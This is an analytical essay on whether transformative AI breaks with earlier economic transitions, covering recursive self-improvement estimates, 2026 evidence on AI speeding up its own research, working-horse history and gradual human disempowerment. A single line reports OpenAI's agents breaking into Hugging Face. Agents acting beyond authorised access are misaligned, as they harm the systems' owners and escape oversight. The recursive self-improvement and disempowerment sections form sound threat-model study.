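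On this view, it is a mistake to think of the models as minds. Farrell and colleagues would rather people asked the kinds of questions about AI that they ask about print or television. One is whether AI will make culture more uniform, since models are most accurate about what is common in their training data. Another is whether the money will go to writers or to the companies that distribute their work. Earlier societies answered such questions with editors, libel laws and financial regulators, which took a lot of effort to set up.

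This describes chatbots well but coding agents less well, because they act on other computers as well as summarising what people have written. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which no library catalogue could have done. Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems might be more like agents, but say that making today's models larger won't produce such systems. Coding agents combine large models with further training and access to tools, so the two kinds of system now look harder to distinguish.

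A cultural technology can also have large effects. Farrell and colleagues say that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If Henrich is right that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, a large improvement in how people store and recombine it could matter more than a new source of power. The comparison with print is therefore a reason not to treat AI as a new species, but only a weak argument against a new phase of growth.

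### A disagreement about history

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, Farrell and colleagues with print, and Hanson with farming. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat the choice of comparison as central to the dispute. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who share little except doubt that it will. They think the two camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether new ideas will keep coming faster than new obstacles.

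Both camps have made bad predictions by extending a curve. In a 1909 essay, the historian Henry Adams applied the phase rule from physical chemistry to human thought and concluded that the progress of thought would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. At the time, electric motors supplied about a quarter of American factory power and had hardly affected productivity. The sceptic Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the lists of milestones behind the singularity graphs, believes that all growth eventually levels off. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

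Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists, who they say must show that machines can be intelligent, that the long-run patterns of history will continue and that technology will keep improving exponentially. But predicting that AI will follow the path of electricity also assumes that a historical pattern will continue. And some arguments for a transition need less than Fisher and Severini suppose. Hanson's, for example, does not depend on whether philosophers would call the machines intelligent.

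They also say that nobody can answer their questions scientifically, which seems too pessimistic about the last one. Economists have measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. Fisher and Severini cite one such study, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If AI removes obstacles faster than new ones appear, that figure should improve.

### What the figures for 2026 show

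The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in four or five years. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, but the survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI. Adoption can also be a poor guide to productivity gains, since motors supplied more than half of factory power (see the table) before they did much for productivity.

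Large companies have gone further in adopting AI but have reported little benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the electricity comparison, though profits are a poor measure of what a technology achieves. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers.

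Software is a harder test for the view that AI is a normal technology, because programmers took up AI early and their products need no factories, so they don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out. In September 2026 MIT Sloan described research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

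A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code used to take 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest went into deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent, of the old effort, so the same people can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if the coding took no time, they could produce only 56 per cent more. The 36 per cent was chosen to match the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern. The missing downloads also fit their view, since people have limited time to try new programs.

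However, by the same calculation, if AI also did the testing and planning 2.8 times as fast, there could be 2.8 times as many releases. The gain is small while a few slow tasks remain and grows quickly once they are gone, as in Hanson's picture of the sea and the plateau. The software figures are good evidence that such tasks still existed when the research was done, but much weaker evidence of how long they will last.

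The growth in users and revenue, however, suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. At the end of 1886, three years after the first factory motor, about 250 motors of the leading make were running in the United States. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, a year after launch, and 800 million in October 2025. Part of the difference is that ChatGPT reached people through phones and networks they already had, whereas a factory needed wires and a generator to run a motor.

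Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, because paying customers presumably expect to gain something. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. A source quoted by Reuters said Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is only about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1 per cent in a little over two years and 10 per cent in a little over four.

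On Hanson's account, a new growth mode should start this way, but so do many products that merely become popular. We cannot use total revenue to distinguish the two until it is large enough for its growth either to slow or to speed up growth in the rest of the economy. We cannot use low productivity figures in 2026 to distinguish them either.

### Who redesigns the factory

The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI could help with its own adoption and improvement, which motors could not do. Engineers and managers took a generation to work out how to organise factories without shafts, persuade their colleagues and train people for the new layouts. An AI system that can do an engineer's work could do much of this, and it could also contribute to the research that improves AI. If so, the forty years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge of the 1920s reflect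 how fast people adapt without such help, and they are a poor guide to how long adapting to AI will take.

The reply also applies to wages. Like the mills and railways in Allen's account, electric factories needed workers, and employers paid well for reliable ones who could follow written instructions. AI that could do the new jobs too would remove that reason for wages to rise.

Defenders of the normal view answer that much of the delay came from physical work and existing investments rather than slow thinking. People had to build power stations and string cables, and owners saw no reason to abandon factories that still worked. A perfect plan for an electric factory, delivered in 1890, would not have made electricity cheap or worn out a steam engine any sooner. AI faces similar limits in chip factories, power supplies, medical trials and courts. Makrehchi uses such limits as one of his tests,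 under which AI stays within the familiar pattern as long as computing power, energy and data constrain it.

This answer is right that such limits exist, but they do not impose a fixed delay. In the example of the two factories, the firm kept its steam engine because the electric factory cost $95 a batch in total and the old one only $90. If the new factory had cost $60 in total, the firm would have scrapped a sound building at once. Old equipment therefore protects people for decades from a somewhat better technology, such as electric motors, but hardly at all from a vastly better one. Whether AI will be somewhat or vastly better than an office full of people depends mainly on how much of the work people still have to do.

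Institutions can also move faster than the American case suggests. British electricity supply was a patchwork of small local companies until Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926. The board had built most of a national grid by 1933.

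## AI that improves AI

Unlike an electric motor, AI can help design its successors. If AI came to do most of that work, the design process would itself keep changing. This is the strongest reason to expect a break in mechanism. Yudkowsky made the argument in 2008, when it was almost pure speculation. By late 2026, AI companies were measuring how much of their research AI did, so parts of the argument had become testable.

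### The protected optimiser

Yudkowsky says that new epochs of life began with rare changes to the meta level, the process that does the optimising. These changes, such as sex, cells and DNA, were simple ideas that a good programmer might have in the first ten minutes of planning a system. Science is the nearest human equivalent, but it only gives people instructions for how to think. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, did not start thinking by that rule, because nobody can rewrite their own brain.

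In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky calls an optimiser "protected" if what it produces does not change it. If an AI could redesign itself completely, only the laws of physics would be protected, and they do not optimise anything.

He adds that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from permission to rewrite its brain. In other posts from 2008 he gave examples of self-improvement that stopped. A compiler turns programmers' code into a form that computers can run. If it also makes programs faster, it can process its own code and become faster itself, but a second pass brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb. It designed the fleets with which Lenat won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, and then it ran out of useful revisions.

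Today's AI research only partly fits Yudkowsky's picture. The optimiser that produces a language model consists of researchers, their experiments and a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. AI agents now write much of the code for this, so they change part of the optimiser. But people still set the research goals, and agents cannot quickly replace the chips. A partly protected optimiser could still improve much faster than a fully protected one. How much faster depends on the strength of the feedback, which we can't infer from the comparison with sex and science.

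### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson replied that innovation had been improving innovation for a long time. Writing, cities, printing and computers all made people better at inventing, yet no single project used them to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because ideas spread and everyone depends on other people's tools. One of his examples was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s to help the team build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and shared editing on screen. His team was years ahead of everyone else, but its lead did not grow. Its funding dwindled, and many members took their ideas to Xerox.

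Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse speeds up a small part of an engineer's day and hardly helps with the thinking behind the next invention. Suppose a tool makes a team 5 per cent more productive, which helps the team find a further gain of 1 per cent, then another of 0.2 per cent. The gains never add up to much more than 6 per cent. An AI that did the thinking itself would improve that thinking, which Engelbart could not do.

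Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it came mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which no project could improve quickly by itself. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter much more.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives Hanson some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's working time. The individual improvements were small, but a company running thousands of capable AI researchers could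 put in that many hours in a day. METR let six models start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000. AI agents had so far contributed only a little.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would improve at an accelerating rate. I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Thorstad replies that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for instance, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research may also depend on some slow step that extra intelligence does not speed up. He also points to fields where performance rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially, such as computer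 chess, where he looks at program ratings. He considers sustained acceleration a very strong claim that needs strong evidence, and he finds little.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks the apples on the low branches, but people have to pick the rest. A better AI model is like a taller robot, which can quickly pick another batch. This explains how AI can make a burst of discoveries without lasting acceleration.

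Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find is a good one because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that self-improvement must stall. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate for decades while ideas became harder to find, because the number of researchers grew. AI could add researchers much faster than universities can. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

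The argument from chess is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Progress that is linear in ratings is therefore exponential in odds, and nothing about chess makes either scale the right one for intelligence. People who predict an intelligence explosion face the same problem. Economists mostly avoid it by measuring efficiency, which is how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of ability.

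### The research equation

To describe the race between more research and harder ideas, they use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^φ·L^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. The lower φ is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

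Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c′·A^(φ+λ)

where c′ is another constant. Growth speeds up if φ + λ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. As long as φ itself is below 1, this is the same as asking whether

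r = λ/(1 − φ)

is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. If *r* is above 1, a doubling of efficiency therefore supplies more than enough labour for the next doubling to come sooner.

In the simplest case φ is zero, *r* equals λ, and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

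| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Setting φ to zero simplifies the arithmetic, but it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is unlikely. Setting λ to 1 instead hardly changes the result. φ then has to be one-sixth for *r* to be 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

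The equation has the same form as Kremer's, with chips and software in place of births. That makes the mechanism less of a break than Yudkowsky suggests, though feedback through software could be much faster than feedback through births.

### Scarce chips and slow training runs

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of experiments is fixed. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by only about 41 per cent, and *r* is half what it would be if experiments grew in step with labour. An *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.6, so software progress slows down over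 time instead of speeding up.

If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, a million AI researchers waiting for the same chips would discover little more than a thousand would. But good researchers choose better experiments, and efficient software lets each chip run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Data may be scarce too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate endless mathematics problems for its successors and keep those with answers a computer can check, but many other skills have no such check.

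The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so progress need not slow down even if *r* is below 1. In a loop with a strength of 0.5, each 1 per cent of progress from new chips or staff leads to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, to a total of 2 per cent. Research would eventually settle at twice the pace it would have without the loop. At a strength of 0.9, it would settle at ten times that pace. A loop below the threshold can therefore still change the world very quickly, and for the first few years it would look much like one above it.

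*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a different problem, that each trip around the loop takes time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to train a new model before it can help with the next. If dA/dt = A² and *A* starts at 1, *A* reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement comes only once per unit, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every step.

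The loop could reach infinity in a finite time only if each trip around it kept getting shorter, with no lower limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case. Researchers who run on computers double the computers' speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. Nobody can build chip factories on that schedule. The length of the loop also affects how much control people have. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last. The reaction doubled every two minutes or so, slowly enough to control by hand, because a little under 1 per cent of the neutrons came out seconds late.

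### Estimates of the loop's strength

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an *r* of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, far below the threshold. Estimates for AI software are higher. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 1, because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips.

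These estimates would settle the matter only if AI did all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers such systems and describes the hypothesis that they would set off a runaway loop. For today's AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by two more numbers, the effect of software efficiency on AI's abilities and the effect of those abilities on research effort.

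Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when there was little proof that AI helped engineers. Compounded over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point, or about 0.6 of the required 15 per cent. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Two of them describe the calculation as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

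This estimate of the loop's strength could be too low or too high. One of the listed estimates puts growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop already passes it. But Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts the engineers' reports and guesses that the true speed-up is about 1.55-fold. A point is then worth less than 3 per cent, under a fifth of the original threshold. A reasonable person could therefore put the loop's strength anywhere from about 0.2 to a little over 1.

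The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is near the bottom of that range. He wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, but granted that he could be wrong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should add less speed than the last, further progress would need exponentially more chips and money, and there was no sign yet that AI was improving faster. It also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has been getting more expensive.

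The wider economy could still grow explosively even if the research loop is weak. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can do ordinary jobs as well as research, so that people can invest output in more AI workers and machines. Doubling both might nearly double output without any new ideas, so new ideas would need to add only a little for growth to accelerate. On their figures, an *r* of 0.32 would be enough if doubling the workers and machines raised output by about 60 per cent. They gave roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. This loop depends on factories and power stations, so it would probably be slower than the research loop.

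### What AI could do by September 2026

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The trend steepened in 2024, before AI did much research, so the faster doubling isn't clear evidence that AI was speeding up its own improvement. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was about as much as METR's tasks could measure.

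In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, research would go only 35 per cent faster even if Claude did its part instantly and people did the rest as before. Anthropic said at the time that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

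Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research, which such an index can miss. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but they give some evidence that choosing what to try and judging what a result means were harder for AI than writing the code. OpenAI's experience was similar. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene.

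### A doubling at Anthropic

Newer evidence has weakened Naam's last argument. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

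That is the best evidence so far that the loop has a large effect, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but said that publishing the details would help others go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial incentive to report fast progress.

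The result also depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Much of the case for a speed-up comes from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks AI may be able to take over its own improvement within a year.

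The figures from interviews and internal polls are more striking but deserve less weight. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. If they did 12 times as much useful research, models should have been improving far more than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated the gain or something else, such as limited computing power for experiments, held progress back. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which slightly favours the first explanation.

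Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the doubling threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The admission is important because the company has a safety policy at stake, but it relies on a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

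Even a real doubling would not show that the loop had become self-sustaining, because a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself could eventually produce a doubling. Companies have been buying more AI labour as well as better AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, part of its acceleration came from growth in spending that cannot continue at that rate.

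### Telling a new regime from the old trend

The main test is whether progress keeps accelerating when outside inputs do not. The table applies this test to results that might appear in the next few years.

| Result | Could a loop below the threshold produce it? |
|---|---|
| AI leads most of the work at an AI company | Yes |
| Time horizons keep doubling every three or four months | Yes, this is the existing trend |
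| Agents make many discoveries in one area and then stall | Yes, as in the apple-picking model |
| Models improve two or three times as fast as before, year after year | Yes, while chips and staff keep growing |
| Each generation of models improves faster than the last for several years, with no extra growth in chips or staff | Only if the loop is close to the threshold |
| Progress speeds up while chips and staff stay the same | No |

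By this standard, nothing METR or Anthropic had published by mid-November 2026 demonstrated a new regime, though their publications made one look much closer than Naam thought in September. The strength of the loop also changes, so an estimate based on the past two years can be out of date when it appears. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. That is a reasonable guess for the parts of research that a computer can check quickly. Other parts, such as finding out whether a new design still works in a very large training run, are slow and expensive to check and have no equivalent in mathematics.

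An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. The first could sustain their own improvement while the second lagged for lack of data. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics but still be bad at running a building site. They also show how a spurt can end. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient, overall efficiency can at most double.

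Narayanan now treats this kind of feedback as a limit on his own theory. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the view of AI as a normal technology is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. He still does not expect any result inside a laboratory to suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about facts that a company could help establish. It could give some randomly chosen research teams an older model and others a newer one for several months, then compare what they achieved for each point on the index. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wished they had.

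## Working horses and the position of humans after the transition

Transformative AI could also differ from earlier transitions in how it affects people, with or without a self-sustaining research loop. Farming and industry harmed many people, but both still needed human workers, inventors and rulers. AI might fill all three roles. No group of people has ever had machines replace them in all three, so writers on the subject often compare humans to American working horses, whose work machines did take over.

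### How the horses disappeared

Machines at first increased the demand for horses. In the nineteenth century railways replaced stagecoaches, but people needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. Between 1840 and 1900 the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold, to over 21 million. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number on farms at 26.7 million, in 1918.

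Motor vehicles emptied the towns of horses first. About 3.5 million lived off farms in 1910 and only 380,000 in 1925. On the farms it took longer, as figures from Olmstead and Rhode and from Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, show:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
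| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Early tractors could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing maize. A model that could weed between the rows went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors good at hauling. Most farmers who bought a tractor kept some horses until tractors could do every job. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules.

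Farmers mostly stopped breeding these animals; nobody hunted them as people had hunted the moa. Olmstead and Rhode find that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of raising one, reduced the number of foals per horse by 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s horses made up less than a third of the new pulling power that farmers acquired, though they still supplied most of the existing power. The decline was therefore well under way before it was obvious in the fields. Slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, but almost half by 1956, mainly for pet food.

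### Why comparative advantage did not save them

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing. In a hypothetical case, a tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 20 loads in a day, while a team of horses can plough 1 acre or haul 5 loads. The tractor is ten times as good at ploughing but only four times as good at hauling. A farmer who has both gets the most done by ploughing with the tractor and hauling with the horses.

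Comparative advantage does not settle what the horses' work is worth. If a tractor costs $8 a day to hire and can haul the team's five daily loads for $2, the team's work is worth up to $2 a day. A farmer who spends $1.20 a day on feed and care will keep the team. If the price of hiring a tractor falls to $4 a day, the same work is worth at most $1, and the team costs more than it earns, even though its comparative advantage in hauling has not changed. A comment on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about people, that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone gets paid.

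Falling prices kept horses in work for a while. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and feed became cheaper too. But a horse's work cannot cost less than its feed, however little the owner paid for the horse.

Horses also lost value in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals, and Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South. AI could similarly lower pay in jobs it cannot do if the people it displaces all apply for them.

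### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had. In a fuller version, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he says that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He had argued in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over the work of the nervous system (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

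In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) also uses horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. He applies it to a farm that is changing over to tractors. If the harvest stays the same while nine-tenths of the horses go, output per horse rises tenfold, although the horses are no better at their work and the farm needs them less. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that an economy still needs its workers.

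More than forty years later, most people in rich countries still live mainly on what they earn. Leontief was wrong at least about the timing, and perhaps about more. But the history of horses suggests this is only limited reassurance, because machines raised the demand for horses for most of a century before they destroyed it.

### What people have that horses lacked

People can learn new work and use new machines. In a simple model described in a comment on *Learning more from horse employment history*, people can stay employed at a living wage indefinitely if the tools that make them more productive improve fast enough. But if those tools improve by 1 or 2 per cent a year and full automation improves by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. At 2 and 10 per cent, people's position relative to the machines halves about every nine years.

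Customers may also value some things because a person provides them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship, but adds that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before. The United States had 5.3 million in 1999, nearly all for recreation. Those horses may live well, but the drop in their number is not reassuring about how many jobs this kind of demand would support.

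Ownership is a much better protection. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers. AI then raises output to 1,000, and the workers' share falls to 5 per cent. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, but the owners of land, machines and companies receive 950 instead of 40. Unlike horses, people own nearly all of these assets. If they owned them equally, they could all stop working and be far richer than before. But the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so most people would need governments to pass some of the gains on to them.

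Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will limit production in the long run, because investment cannot create more of them, and that wages may then fall below the cost of living. People could be worse off than working horses in this respect, because tractors made feed cheaper by not eating hay, while computers use electricity and land that people also want. AI could therefore raise the cost of living while it lowers pay.

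### Gradual disempowerment

People's best defences are therefore property, votes and the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these defences could weaken once nobody needs human work. They say economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well, partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they cannot function without people. AI could end that dependence, and people would then lose much of their power to steer.

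In the American economy, about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of demand. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. If most income came from AI, companies would do better by supplying whoever controlled that income, including other companies' AI systems.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed governments to educate people and give them political rights. Their evidence includes rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can take less notice of their citizens. Even a dictator has needed human soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI could supply both the soldiers and the revenue.

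The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it left few people alive.

None of this requires AI systems to plot against anyone. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because a rival might do it first. Remedies in one area can also create problems in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Farmers stopped breeding horses, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to similarly stop training for jobs that they think AI will soon do, which would make the change harder to reverse.

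They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the world. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more art and reach more people than ever, yet remain marginal in the states that surround them. In the harsher one, the economy is very rich, but people cannot afford food, land or energy and may die out.

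This argument depends on whether governments treat people well only because they need them. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one, which suggests that laws and habits can outlast the bargain that produced them. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes. Many governments also look after pensioners well, though most pensioners do no paid work. But pensioners can vote, and so can workers who expect to grow old themselves. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all its citizens, so the central claim is plausible but untested.

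### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and fight over it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also doubts that the change would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

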